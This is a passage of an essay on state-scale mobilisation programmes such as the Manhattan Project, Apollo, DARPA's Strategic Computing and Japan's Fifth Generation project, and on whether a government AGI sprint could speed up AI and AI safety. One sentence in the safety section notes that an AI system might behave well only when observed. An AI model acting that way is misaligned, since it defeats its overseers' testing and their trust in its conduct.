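# State-Scale Mobilisation Programmes for Technologies with Safety Implications

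## What a state-scale mobilisation programme is

A state-scale mobilisation programme is a publicly directed effort that urgently concentrates money and talent on one technological mission, with spending large enough to show up in national accounts. The two standard examples are the United States' Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and its Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. The usual modern example is Operation Warp Speed, the US federal drive for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Politicians and researchers keep proposing new programmes for clean energy, cancer and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence.

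There are so few precedents that the choice of which cases to count matters a great deal. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) considers what it would take for a government to race towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at or above human level across cognitive tasks). Levin and Maas acknowledge that no clear threshold defines a Manhattan Project-sized effort, and treat massive funding and strategic urgency as the essentials. Those two criteria would also cover a rearmament drive or a bank rescue, so the definition here adds public direction and a single technological mission. A programme must meet all four criteria.

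### The four marks

Public direction means that a government chooses the goal, controls the money and can end the work, even if it doesn't employ the workers. Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) puts the Manhattan Project's workforce at a little over 125,000 contractors at its peak in June 1944, not counting several thousand military personnel. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Manhattan Engineer District, the army body in charge, worked in many ways like a large construction company, buying sites, letting contracts and putting up housing. Levin and Maas think a future AGI project could even take the form of secret state support for private firms. Such a project would still count as publicly directed, provided the state set the goal.

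A single mission is one whose success an outsider could check. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 comparison for members of Congress, sums up each programme's mission in a sentence. The Manhattan Project was to make a nuclear bomb, and Apollo was to land Americans on the Moon and return them safely. This slightly simplifies Apollo. NASA, the US space agency, listed five goals for it, including pre-eminence in space and scientific exploration of the Moon, but only the landing had a clear test of success.

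Pooling means concentrating money and specialists in one project instead of spreading them across many. The Manhattan Project sequestered its top scientists at a remote site, but Levin and Maas point out that an AI project could do without this, since computing needs less concentrated infrastructure than experimental physics did.

Urgency, finally, means that a government spends enough to avoid delay that the sums are noticeable relative to the whole economy. Levin and Maas loosely suggest that such a programme compresses a decade or more of work into about three and a half years, as with the atomic bomb, or at most eight, as with the Moon landing. Governments in a hurry also tolerate cost increases that would end an ordinary contract. The Congressional Research Service records an early estimate of about $148 million for the Manhattan Project, covering 1942 to 1944. The final cost, over a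 somewhat longer period, was $2.2 billion.

The marks also help to date a programme. The US government had an official Uranium Committee from October 1939, but by Ord's account it spent only about $15 million in the first three years. Ord dates the major commitment to September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the project received the AA-1 priority rating. The next three years cost more than a hundred times as much as the previous three. So for the first half of the war, the United States had a state atomic programme but had not mobilised. The other great powers also had programmes but did not mobilise them during the war. Japan had about 100 researchers, and the Soviet Union in 1943 had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The Soviet Union scaled up its programme immediately after Hiroshima.

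### Cost and scale

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with the federal energy research that followed the 1973 oil embargo. It reported costs in 2008 dollars. The 2025 dollar figures below are those costs multiplied by 1.47 to account for inflation across the economy, based on the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (implicit price deflator)*.

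| Programme | Fiscal years | Total cost (2025 dollars) | Average per year | Peak share of GDP | Peak share of federal spending | Peak workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 (5) | $32 billion | $6 billion | 0.4% | 1.0% | about 125,000 (Ord) |
| Apollo | 1960–1973 (14) | $144 billion | $10 billion | 0.4% | 2.2% | no figure in the comparison |
| Energy technology R&D | 1975–1980 (6) | $59 billion | $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | no figure in the comparison |

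Ord gives two values for the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. In one passage he writes that it used about a two-thousandth of GDP (0.05%) at its peak, and in another he gives 0.4%. His spending figures support the second value. He puts the total to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, with 51% of it spent in 1944, or about $930 million that year. GDP in fiscal 1944 was $209.2 billion, according to the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*, so the project's share was a little over 0.4%. The two-thousandth figure is too low by a factor of about nine.

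A note under the Congressional Research Service's table also wrongly gives 1946 as the Manhattan Project's peak year. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944 as the year of highest spending. The table's percentages fit 1944, when federal outlays were about $91 billion, of which $930 million is 1%.

Apollo cost more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project but took the same share of GDP at its peak, 0.4%, because the American economy had grown so much in between. Share of GDP is therefore a better guide than dollars to a country's effort. Levin and Maas applied the 0.4% to the US economy of 2020 and arrived at roughly $80 billion a year, several times what either programme spent in its peak year, even after adjusting for inflation. The share of federal spending is harder to interpret, because the Manhattan Project looks modest on that measure only because the government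 was also fighting a world war. Ord estimates that the bomb's entire cost equalled nine days of American war spending.

The energy row is included as a contrast, since US energy research falls outside the definition because it lacked a single mission. Between 1975 and 1980 the federal government spent about as much on energy technology in an average year as it had on Apollo. But Apollo's funding rose to a sharp peak of about $23 billion in 1966, at 2025 prices, while energy research never took more than 0.1% of GDP. By 2008 energy spending had reached about $173 billion over 35 years, which is more than Apollo's total. President Jimmy Carter called the energy effort the "moral equivalent of war", and some of the funding was on a wartime scale, but the Congressional Research Service found that the effort was divided between diversity of supply, commercial viability and environmental protection.

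Three rows are too few to set an exact threshold. A reasonable floor is on the order of 0.1% of GDP in the peak year, and borderline cases will have to be judged by the other marks.

### Neighbouring instruments

Governments have many other ways to obtain technology, and several look like mobilisation from a distance.

Ordinary procurement is the closest thing to a mobilisation programme, since in both the state directs the work, pays for it and takes delivery. A mobilisation programme is also urgent, so a large budget alone does not make one. The F-35 fighter programme costs around $16 billion a year on the figures Levin and Maas used in 2020, about as much as the Manhattan Project in its most expensive year. But the United States is spreading the spending over a projected 60 years, for an aircraft that they describe as an evolutionary improvement on its predecessors, and it is not reorganising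 the country's engineering talent around the programme.

With a subsidy, private firms choose and own the projects, and the state makes them affordable. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support large energy projects that industry thought too uncertain to take on alone. It closed in 1986, after energy prices had fallen and the Reagan administration had withheld its support. With regulation, the state changes what firms may or must do, but builds nothing itself and leaves the spending to others. Some experts cited by the Congressional Research Service thought that rules and economic incentives did more than new inventions to get energy technology into use, so mobilisation may be the wrong tool even for an urgent problem.

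Nationalisation concerns who owns the firms, and it can happen without mobilisation, or mobilisation without it. A state can own a railway for fifty years without asking it to do anything new, and the Manhattan Project ran largely on contractors. The two are easy to confuse in the AI debate because some proposals involve both. A centralised AGI project, meaning one government-led project that absorbs or replaces a country's competing AGI developers, might require the state to take over those companies, or it might work by contract. The choice affects who holds power afterwards.

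Between 1998 and 2003, the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency for medical research, doubled. Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* groups this budget surge with Apollo as a "moonshot", and the label fits the way the budget grew. But the extra money went to research groups across biomedicine, each with its own questions, rather than to a single mission that could end and release its workers to other things. When growth stopped, the larger population of scientists had nowhere else to go and competed for flat funds, and the success rate of grant applications fell from 30% to 12%.

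### Big science and other hard cases

International big science projects pass more of the tests than anything else on this list. The Human Genome Project, which set out to read the complete human genetic sequence, had public money and a goal that was easy to state. The same is true of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that a group of countries is building together, and the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Levin and Maas consider such projects arguably comparable to the atomic bomb or the Moon landing in purely engineering terms.

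By their figures, the genome project spent the equivalent of $400 million a year for 13 years, and the collider about $475 million a year during a decade of construction. ITER, the most expensive of the three, was on course in 2020 to cost just under $2 billion a year. Matching the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would take $80 billion a year, about forty times ITER's spending and two hundred times the genome project's. Several countries also shared the cost of each of the three projects.

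Small budgets are perhaps a result of a lack of urgency. The partners in ITER build it jointly, so none of them has a rival to beat, and without a rival or an emergency no finance ministry will pay extra for speed. The International Space Station supports this reading. It cost some $11–15 billion a year over ten years, close to the minimum scale for a mobilisation, but it does not count as one because finishing late would not have done serious harm. The technology itself does not determine whether a programme qualifies. A fusion programme would qualify, even though ITER does not, if a government believed that a competitor was about to master fusion and spent half a percent of GDP on getting there first.

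A private industry that outspends every past programme is harder to classify. In 2020 Levin and Maas assumed that effort on this scale was effectively beyond the means of the private sector. This is no longer true, as the largest American technology companies now invest more in a single year, much of it in AI, than the whole Apollo programme cost. Measured by national accounts, AI development is already larger than the Manhattan Project. However, it is not a mobilisation programme, because no government sets the goal and the companies duplicate one another's work, hide their results from each other and pool nothing outside their own firms.

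In 1942 only a state could have raised the money for the bomb, so public direction and large scale arrived together. Where private capital is already abundant, government intervention mostly changes who is in charge and how many separate efforts there are. The need for more money is therefore a weaker argument for a state AI project than it was in 2020, and the case now has to rest on the benefits of public direction and of combining separate efforts.

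### "Manhattan Project" as a slogan

In American politics, the name "Manhattan Project" has long meant little more than "a lot of money, soon, for something important". In January 2009 a member of the House of Representatives introduced a bill called the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence. It had seven missions: cheaper alternative vehicles, efficient buildings, a large solar plant, biofuel, carbon capture, the treatment of radioactive waste and nuclear fusion. It would have offered cash prizes for progress, which is close to the opposite of pooling resources because the state waits to see who enters. It would also have created a commission to plan for full energy independence within 20 years. The House rejected the text that June by 256 votes to 172. The comparison remains popular, and the Trump administration used it when launching the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy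 programme for AI in science.

The slogan misleads even about the Manhattan Project itself. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) describes the bomb as arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research, as most of the money went into plants for making nuclear fuel. People mostly remember the physicists, partly because their story is more fun to tell and partly because the physics was the easiest part to declassify. Anyone who uses the popular version as a template is likely to hire brilliant people but neglect the industrial production.

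A stricter definition must also include programmes that failed. The Manhattan Project achieved its technical goal, so a politician who uses its name for a new programme suggests that the new one will succeed too. If only successful programmes counted, "mobilisation works" would be true by definition, and no historical evidence could test it.

*Issues in Science and Technology* questions whether these programmes form a class at all. It argues that moonshots are unique historical events, each with its own agency and politics, and that separate case studies will teach us more than a general theory. This seems right for measuring economic returns, because nobody can say with confidence what America would have looked like without Apollo, and averaging Apollo with the NIH doubling would not help. The four marks, however, only identify a type of decision that governments have made more than once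 and are considering again. They leave open whether the consequences of those decisions have anything in common.

### Safety-relevant technologies and three different aims

A safety-relevant technology is one whose failure, misuse or absence could cause mass harm, for example if a reactor fails, someone misuses a weapon, or no vaccine is available when a pandemic starts. Apollo does not clearly meet this description. The Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, but the programme's failures did not threaten whole populations. While Apollo is good evidence about mobilisation in general, it is therefore poor evidence about mobilising around mass danger. Energy is a mixed case because the Congressional Research Service judged the threat motivating energy programmes to be largely economic, with climate change as a slower risk.

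States mobilise around dangerous technologies for different reasons. They may want the hazardous technology itself, as the United States wanted the atomic bomb. They may expect someone to build it regardless and hope to build it more safely than others would, which is a common argument for a government-led AGI project. Or they may want protection from a hazard, in which case they run a protective programme to produce a safeguard, such as a vaccine.

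Whether a programme is defensive is better judged by what it makes than by its motive, since almost any government will describe its intentions as protective. The scientists who pressed Washington to speed up atomic research in 1939 feared a German bomb, so the Manhattan Project would count as defensive by motive, even though it produced a weapon.

The aims also differ in how much a government has to know about its rivals. A vaccine against a circulating disease is useful whatever other countries are doing. Building a hazardous technology in order to make it safer makes sense only if someone else really was going to build it soon and less safely. Governments can get this badly wrong. Fear of the German bomb programme got the American one started, but Wellerstein concludes that the Germans were "not very close at all" to a bomb, because their programme never reached industrial production.

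## When extra money and people can shorten the path

A government needs to know whether a technology is close for anyone before it worries about how close its rivals are. Levin and Maas argue that if the United States had devoted 0.4%, 4% or even 40% of GDP to the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known what to spend the money on. Otto Hahn did not discover fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei that gives the bomb its energy, until December 1938.

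It is unclear whether heavy spending in 1932 would have brought that discovery forward. Ord notes that Enrico Fermi's team had been splitting uranium since 1934 while believing they were making new, heavier elements. Ida Noddack proposed the right explanation that same year, but she offered no proof and her paper had little influence. If more laboratories had repeated the experiment, someone might have caught the mistake sooner. But the equipment was already good enough, and more money would not reliably have corrected a misreading shared across the profession.

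### Runway and surface area

Levin and Maas use "runway" for the stage at which the main theory is settled and a massive engineering effort could finish the job within a few years. A "sprint" is a massively funded attempt to cover the runway quickly. Whether a problem has reached the runway depends on its "surface area", meaning how far people can divide it into defined parts and work on them at the same time.

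The discovery of fission almost immediately made it possible for more people to work on the bomb problem at once. In the six years before the discovery was announced, only two physicists, Leo Szilard and Lev Landau, had thought of a neutron chain reaction. Once they knew about fission, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each had the idea independently within about a week. By April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team had measured the neutrons that fission releases and published that there were enough to sustain a chain reaction. By 1942 the problem had split into parts that different teams could work on, such as enrichment, metallurgy and explosive lenses.

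Ord draws a related distinction between progress through insight, which needs rare talent, and progress through grind, which money and labour can buy. The two American atomic bomb designs show the difference. The uranium bomb was conceptually simple, but separating its fuel took more money and low-skilled labour than any earlier industrial project. Plutonium was comparatively cheap to produce, but a plutonium bomb needed implosion, an extremely difficult technique in which shaped explosives crush the metal inwards. Ord doubts that the Americans would have managed it in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. The Americans finished the first bomb of each type within three days of each other, although the uranium route had cost about three times as much. Scientific work made up only 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost, so spending is a poor guide to difficulty.

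Surface area and grind usually go together, but not always. An experiment that takes five years of observation is mostly grind because it needs little insight, but it has little surface area because extra staff can't speed it up. Many rival teams can search for an insight at once, so work with little grind can still have a large surface area. Even then, doubling the number of teams won't double the number of discoveries.

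Even when extra money and people can speed up most of the work on a problem, parts of it may still need new insight. During the war, American and Soviet engineers gave up on using centrifuges to separate uranium, apparently because they had committed too early to one basic design. Separation was the most expensive part of the Manhattan Project, the largest industrial project in history, and centrifuges would have been the cheapest way to do it. After the war, small teams in both countries got centrifuges to work with fairly minor innovations, and the machines proved about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

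### How much time a larger workforce saves

A simple calculation, which is the author's own and does not come from Levin and Maas, gives a feel for the sizes involved. Take a problem that would occupy the existing workforce for ten years. Suppose that a government hires N times as many people, that a fraction f of the work divides evenly among them, and that the rest has to happen in sequence at the old speed. The time needed, in years, is:

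T = 10 × [(1 − f) + f/N]

Computer scientists use the same formula, under the name of Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program runs on more processors.

| Share of the work that divides (f) | 10 times the workforce | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.3 years | 7.0 years | 7.0 years |
| 70% | 3.7 years | 3.1 years | 3.0 years |
| 95% | 17 months | 7 months | 6 months |

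With a hundred times as many workers, the project finishes in about seven months if 95% of the work can be divided among them, and in about seven years if only 30% can. In the 30% case, a further tenfold increase in the workforce would save about ten days.

The formula overstates the benefit of sprinting because it assumes that new recruits are as good as the old ones and that coordinating them takes no effort. It also treats f as fixed and known. But a discovery can raise f suddenly, as fission did, and a government deciding whether to sprint has to guess f because nobody has measured it.

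### Three programmes that started too early

The best-known bad bets come from computing and medicine. The three programmes below each spent far less than 0.1% of GDP a year, so they are not mobilisation programmes by the definition used here, but they are useful as tests of readiness.

Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tried to build machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a human. It planned to advance computer chips, computer architecture and AI software together and connect them. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, puts the cost at just over $1 billion. That is about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.002% of American GDP. DARPA's director also insisted that the programme promise specific products, because he thought Congress and the armed services wouldn't pay for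 it otherwise. *Computer technology*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, lists robotic vehicles for the Army, software to help the Navy manage battles and an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots.

All of these products depended on expert systems, programs that apply many if-then rules taken from human specialists. *ARPA and SCI*, another review of the Roland and Shiman history, reports that existing expert systems ran about 2,000 rules. DARPA promised systems with 30,000 rules that would fire more than a hundred times as fast. Writing rules was slow. MYCIN, an early medical system, had taken 20 person-years to reach 475. At that rate, 30,000 rules would have taken about 1,260 person-years. That is a great deal for a research agency, but it is less than 1% of the 220,000 person-years that Ord estimates for the atomic bomb, so a determined government could have paid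 for it.

But nobody had a theory of how to organise so many rules without losing track of what the system was doing. Expert systems were also bad at handling raw data such as images and sound. Computers soon passed the speeds that DARPA had planned for and later became thousands of times faster, but expert systems running on them still did not become generally intelligent. This is good evidence that the programme lacked knowledge more than it lacked money.

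A rival explanation is that DARPA ran the programme badly. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on it, none of which lasted, and describe constant staff turnover. *ARPA and SCI* gives the managers much less weight, arguing that expert systems and autonomous robots would have disappointed under anyone. This is surely right for expert systems, since no other organisation made them scale either. Roland and Shiman end up close to the same view. They argue that managers could plan Apollo because its components already existed or were within reach, whereas DARPA was trying to schedule inventions.

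DARPA did get useful results for its billion dollars. Its speech recognition and language projects met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. It helped prove that computers with thousands of processors could work, although most problems were hard to program on them. The programme also expanded MOSIS, an earlier DARPA chip-making service that let a student send in a design and receive a working chip within two months for a few hundred dollars. The robotic vehicle failed at the time but was an ancestor of today's self-driving cars. People also credit DART, a logistics planning program, with saving enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay all of DARPA's spending on AI. *ARPA and SCI* is rightly cautious about this claim, since the savings may reflect the cost of war, or the state of military logistics before DART, as much as the value of the research.

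Japan's Fifth Generation project failed in a different way, after reaching its engineering target. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 to build computers that would process knowledge by logical inference, using many processors at once. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives the cost as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. Over the project's 11 years, that is less than $40 million a year. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists five models of the final machine, one with 512 processors. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, reports that the project achieved its goal of 100 million logical inferences a second and calls it an outstanding success. Bibel had known the project's leaders since 1979 and admitted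 that readers might think him biased, but he still put the project's economic impact up to then at "probably close to zero".

Some of the missing knowledge was technical. The project had started from Prolog, a programming language in which the user states facts and rules and the computer searches for what follows from them. When a search fails, Prolog backtracks and tries another path. Backtracking was so hard to combine with parallel processing that the designers switched to a different kind of logic language without it, according to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022). The project also built specialised hardware while ordinary computers were improving quickly. Warren found in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that advanced commercial processors already equalled or beat the project's earlier machines. Tick writes in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that most foreign researchers regarded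 uncompetitive hardware as the project's main failure. Competitive hardware would have helped, but DARPA's experience suggests it would not have been enough, because nobody knew how to get from fast inference to a machine that understood much.

The project's most valuable by-product was probably the researchers it trained. Japanese companies lent it young researchers for about three years at a time, and by Bibel's account hundreds of them learned the state of the art and made contacts abroad before returning to their companies.

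The American virus-cancer programme had a better theory behind it, since scientists knew that viruses caused some cancers in animals. In 1964 Congress gave the National Cancer Institute $10 million to look for a virus behind human leukaemia. The search widened to other cancers, became part of President Nixon's War on Cancer in 1971, and cost tens of millions of dollars a year by the mid-1970s. The programme aimed to find the viruses and then make vaccines against them. Scientists did not yet know that most human cancers come from damage to the cell's own genes. They learned this partly by studying tumour viruses. In 1976 a team led by Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus showed that the cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from normal cells.

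The programme supplied money and materials to many of the laboratories working on such viruses, and their expertise was invaluable when HIV appeared in the 1980s. The original idea also had some merit, as vaccines against hepatitis B and papillomavirus now prevent some liver and cervical cancers. Wellerstein (2012) writes in *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?* that the War on Cancer as a whole did much good and also revealed cancer to be a far bigger problem than many people had realised.

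### Can anyone tell beforehand?

In hindsight, the bomb was ready for a large programme and expert systems were not, but this was much less obvious at the time. Wellerstein describes the Manhattan Project as a huge gamble with long odds in 1942 and 1943, which looks like a sure thing now because it succeeded. The early cost estimates were also far too low. Ord says that if the scientists had known earlier how hard a plutonium bomb would be, they might well have abandoned it, although it worked very well in the end.

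Levin and Maas propose six signals that a field is nearing its runway. The table applies them to the bomb and to Strategic Computing. The entries are the author's judgements.

| Signal | Atomic bomb, 1942 | Strategic Computing, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| A list of sub-problems that add up to the goal | Yes | On paper |
| A known relation between resources and results | In part | No |
| Progress depends more on capital than on talent | Mostly | No |
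| Several routes round each obstacle | Yes | For hardware, but everything needed expert systems |
| Quick feedback from tests | For most components | For chips |
| Well-informed organisations behave as if the time has come | Some did | Yes |

Two of the signals would have misled an observer in 1983. DARPA had a detailed roadmap, with a timeline and a pyramid of technologies leading up to machine intelligence, but solving the lower levels didn't produce the top one. The behaviour of other organisations also looked encouraging, since Japan had begun the Fifth Generation and Warren records that the perceived threat from it prompted new computing programmes in Britain and the United States. Because fear of Japan had prompted these programmes, they weren't independent evidence about AI.

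The relation between resources and results is harder to fake. In 1939 a physicist could measure how many neutrons each fission released and calculate that a chain reaction was possible. Nobody knew in 1983 how much more intelligent a system would become with ten times as many rules, although testing this before promising Congress a robot would have been fairly cheap.

DARPA did find out once the programme was running. Jack Schwartz took over its computing office in 1987, saw little promise in expert systems and soon moved to end the main contracts. So readiness is easier to judge a few years into a programme than at the start, provided its managers are free to change course. Opinions differ on whether the Japanese managers had that freedom. *R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes three stages, with the detailed plans and budget for each depending on the results of the one before. Warren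 thought the fixed duration, milestones and hardware deliverables left too little room to reconsider, while Bibel praised the project for keeping its goals unchanged for so long. All three accounts could be accurate if managers could change the plans at each stage but not the project's goal.

A small early effort can therefore show that a field isn't ready, but it can't prove readiness. Levin and Maas accept this uncertainty and argue that even if nine sprints out of ten are premature, the tenth would matter enough to take the possibility seriously.

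### Is AI on the runway?

In 2020, Levin and Maas described three possibilities for AGI. The field might be approaching a runway but still need basic research. It might already be on one, if enlarging existing models would be enough to reach AGI. Or there might be no runway, if a single cheap discovery would suddenly turn existing systems into AGI.

They thought the first was most likely. One of their main reasons was that no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies had research budgets of more than $10 billion. If anyone could have made a convincing case that a short, intense effort would achieve AGI, those companies would presumably have invested far more.

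They have since done so, on a larger scale than the historical mobilisations. By Levin and Maas's reasoning, a laboratory that suddenly attracts vastly more money has probably found productive ways to use it. Their test therefore now gives the opposite result, which suggests that the people with the best inside information believe more money leads to progress.

But the test only measures belief, so it would have failed in the 1980s. Companies also have reasons to invest that are unrelated to AGI, since an AI system well short of human ability can still earn a lot. The test may also have been wrong in the other direction in 2020. If current methods do lead to AGI, the field was already on the runway when Levin and Maas wrote, and the lack of funding showed only that investors hadn't noticed.

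The technical record is better evidence than the spending. When Levin and Maas wrote, the most startling new system was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that cost an estimated $12 million in computing to train. Its successors have come largely from what Levin and Maas called scaling, the use of larger models, more data and more computing power. Developers have also added training methods that reward a model for reaching correct answers. The resulting systems can carry out long software and mathematical tasks that were beyond GPT-3. In the 1980s, by contrast, more computing power did little to improve expert systems.

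AI also now has something like the known relation between resources and results that Strategic Computing lacked. Researchers have found regular "scaling laws", in which a language model's errors in predicting text decline as its size, data and computing power increase. Before paying for a larger model, a company can use these laws to estimate how much better it will predict text. But no one has an equation that relates these errors to AGI, or even an agreed test for AGI that is as clear as detonating a bomb.

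Sceptics concentrate on this gap. Levin and Maas cite the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for the idea that human thought rests on basic operations nobody has yet discovered. If so, larger models of the present kind will never be enough. Critics of current methods still argue along these lines, pointing out that models need far more examples than a person does, don't go on learning from experience as people do, and can fail oddly on problems unlike those in their training. On this view, high test scores show that developers have become good at whatever they can test, just as the Fifth Generation engineers became good at raising inferences per second. A runway towards very capable tools might then stop short of AGI.

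The sceptics' argument is reasonable, but it has become harder to defend as the same general methods have kept succeeding at tasks that once seemed to need new ideas. Something essential may still be missing, but if so, the gap has not yet stopped progress, whereas the limits of expert systems did so within four years.

Levin and Maas's case against the third possibility, a sudden breakthrough with no runway, is weaker than it looks. They note that the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and similar efforts all reached their goals through large-scale engineering. But these are the standard examples of large engineering projects, so they could hardly have done so any other way. A list of important discoveries would include many that needed no such effort.

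Even if AI is on the runway, a government might not be able to speed it up much. In the calculation above, the first big increase in workforce saves the most time, and private companies may already have paid for that increase. In the most divisible case, going from 100 to 1,000 times the original workforce cuts the time from seven months to six. A government could do more if AI systems became good enough to do the research themselves. In the bomb programme, the shortage of rare talent was a separate limit from money. But if computers could supply insight, a government could buy it, and some of the work that now has to wait for a clever person would become grind.

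### Whether safety is equally ready

Making AI safe is a separate problem with its own tasks, some of which are easy to divide among many workers. A government could usefully hire thousands of people to test systems for dangerous behaviour, protect them from theft and monitor their use.

The central question is how to be confident that a system more capable than its overseers will do what they intend. Most of the six signals are weak for this question. Researchers have not agreed on a list of sub-problems whose solutions would together be enough for safety, and nobody knows how much risk another billion dollars of research would remove. Feedback is also poor, because a safe system and one that only behaves well when observed can produce the same test results, and the most important failures may appear only in systems that don't exist yet.

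Suppose AGI and the means of making it safe would each take ten years at the present pace, and a government then gives both a hundredfold workforce. If 95% of the work on AGI can be divided among more people but only 30% of the work on safety can, AGI arrives in seven months and safety in seven years. The programme expands both workforces equally, yet it opens a gap of more than six years between projects that would otherwise have finished together. The figures are invented, but some gap will appear whenever safety work is harder to divide than capability work.

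Advanced AI systems could narrow the gap between progress in capability and progress in safety in two ways. Some safety problems can be studied properly only by experimenting on such systems, so progress in capability may also allow more safety research. The systems may also be able to do part of that research themselves. But both kinds of help come only when the hazardous system exists or nearly does, and someone still has to judge whether an AI's safety research is sound. Until then, the slow part of the work depends on a small number of very able people. Ord thinks it would have been very difficult for any country to gain many more elite scientists in the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the end of the war.

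## Why a single goal and a single customer matter

A programme can start at the right time, build exactly what it promised and still achieve little because nobody buys the result. Mowery, Nelson and Martin, who study how governments support innovation, raised this objection in *Technology policy and global warming* in 2009, when politicians in several capitals were calling for a Manhattan Project or an Apollo programme to stop climate change. They wanted strong public support for low-carbon technology but thought these two programmes were the wrong model for it.

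### The four premises

The argument rests on four features that the atomic bomb and Moon landing programmes shared, which together make solving the technical problem enough for a programme to succeed. Each programme looked for one specified technical solution. The government designed the programme, paid for it and was effectively the sole customer, since it commissioned the technology and was its only user. Cost and long service life hardly mattered, because each bomb and each Saturn V rocket was used only once. Finally, nobody had to persuade firms or households to adopt the product.

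Yang and Oppenheimer (2007), in *A “Manhattan Project” for climate change?*, write that the price of the bomb mattered little. The government hired companies on cost-plus contracts, which paid all their costs plus a fee, so they could not lose money.

Climate technology has none of these features. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, cars and dairy farms, so no single invention would deal with them. The buyers are firms and households all over the world, many of them spending their own money. They need technology that runs cheaply and reliably for decades, but the first versions of a new technology are usually expensive and break down. Computers needed many small improvements to get from the mainframes of the 1950s to the desktop, and some of those improvements came only because so many people were using computers.

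Adoption is difficult because a clean technology usually has to replace something that already works. A power company knows what a familiar type of plant costs to run and how often it fails, but can only guess at this for a new one. Fossil fuel prices also leave out the damage from emissions, which puts clean technology at a further disadvantage. Established producers stand to lose from the change and have strong reason to resist it, whereas neither the Manhattan Project nor Apollo threatened an industry of that size.

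This argument is weakest where it relies on the variety of the climate problem, since a government could run several programmes with one goal each. Adoption is a much harder problem to avoid. If a new product is cheaper and better than the old one, people will buy it without persuasion, but no government can promise in advance that it will be. Solar power has since fitted this account quite well. Panels became far cheaper over many years, as governments, including Germany's early on, paid people to install them and manufacturers learned from the growing volume.

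The Congressional Research Service also compared programmes by customer, and concluded that success in energy would depend heavily on whether the results were marketable. But it recorded the opposing view that existing technology was inadequate and that private firms would not do the necessary research without government help. Mowery and colleagues would accept most of this, but they object to programmes that end once a technology has been invented.

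### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation and the Apollo fallacy

The United States tested the point after the oil shocks of the 1970s, when it tried to build a synthetic fuels industry. Synthetic fuels, or synfuels, are substitutes for oil and natural gas made from coal, oil shale or similar materials. Engineers already knew how to make them, and Germany had fuelled much of its war effort with petrol made from coal. The 1980 law that created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation set a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and two million by 1992, roughly an eighth of the oil the country was using in 1980. Congress made about $20 billion available at first and foresaw a total of up to $88 billion.

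Yang and Oppenheimer quote Senator J. Bennett Johnston, who predicted that historians would rank the corporation with the Manhattan Project and Apollo as one of the century's three American technological triumphs. The plan depended on oil staying expensive. When oil prices fell, private demand for synfuels vanished, and it became too costly to create a market through subsidies alone. Environmental objections and administrative trouble also weakened the corporation. By the time it closed, it had backed only a handful of projects, and production had never come near even the first target.

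A few demonstration plants would have provided most of the corporation's value as insurance against rising oil prices. That insurance could have been worth having even though prices didn't keep rising, but it didn't require the commercial volumes Congress had set as targets. Those targets made sense only if somebody was going to buy two million barrels a day.

In *The Apollo Fallacy and its Effect on U.S. Energy Policy*, Grossman (2009) uses the term "Apollo fallacy" for the general mistake of treating a commercial problem as an engineering problem. President Kennedy promised to land people on the Moon, whatever it cost. If he had promised affordable holidays there, Grossman points out, Apollo would have been a colossal waste of money. Synfuels, solar water heaters and very efficient cars had all worked in demonstrations, but the difficulty was making them competitive.

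In 1993, for example, the Clinton administration and the three big American carmakers began a $1.5 billion partnership to produce an affordable family car by 2004 that would travel 80 miles on a gallon of petrol. The partnership ended in 2001. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that no reasonable amount of extra money would bring the goal much closer without "breakthrough ideas". The lack of a single goal overlapped here with the lack of readiness that ruined Strategic Computing, because engineers could build a car that efficient but nobody knew how to make it affordable for an ordinary family.

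Grossman also criticises the solar heating programme, which offered tax credits to buyers of home systems. President Carter proposed the credits in April 1977, with a goal of 2.5 million installations by 1985. Congress did not pass them until November 1978, and in the meantime customers put off buying, which hurt the manufacturers. Conventional energy then became cheaper, and few of the firms survived the 1980s. The programme failed even though subsidising buyers is close to what Mowery and colleagues recommend. But they also insist that public support must be stable and credible, and they blame swings in American energy policy for deterring private investors. Still, the episode shows that subsidising a product does not guarantee that people will buy it.

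### Research without regulation

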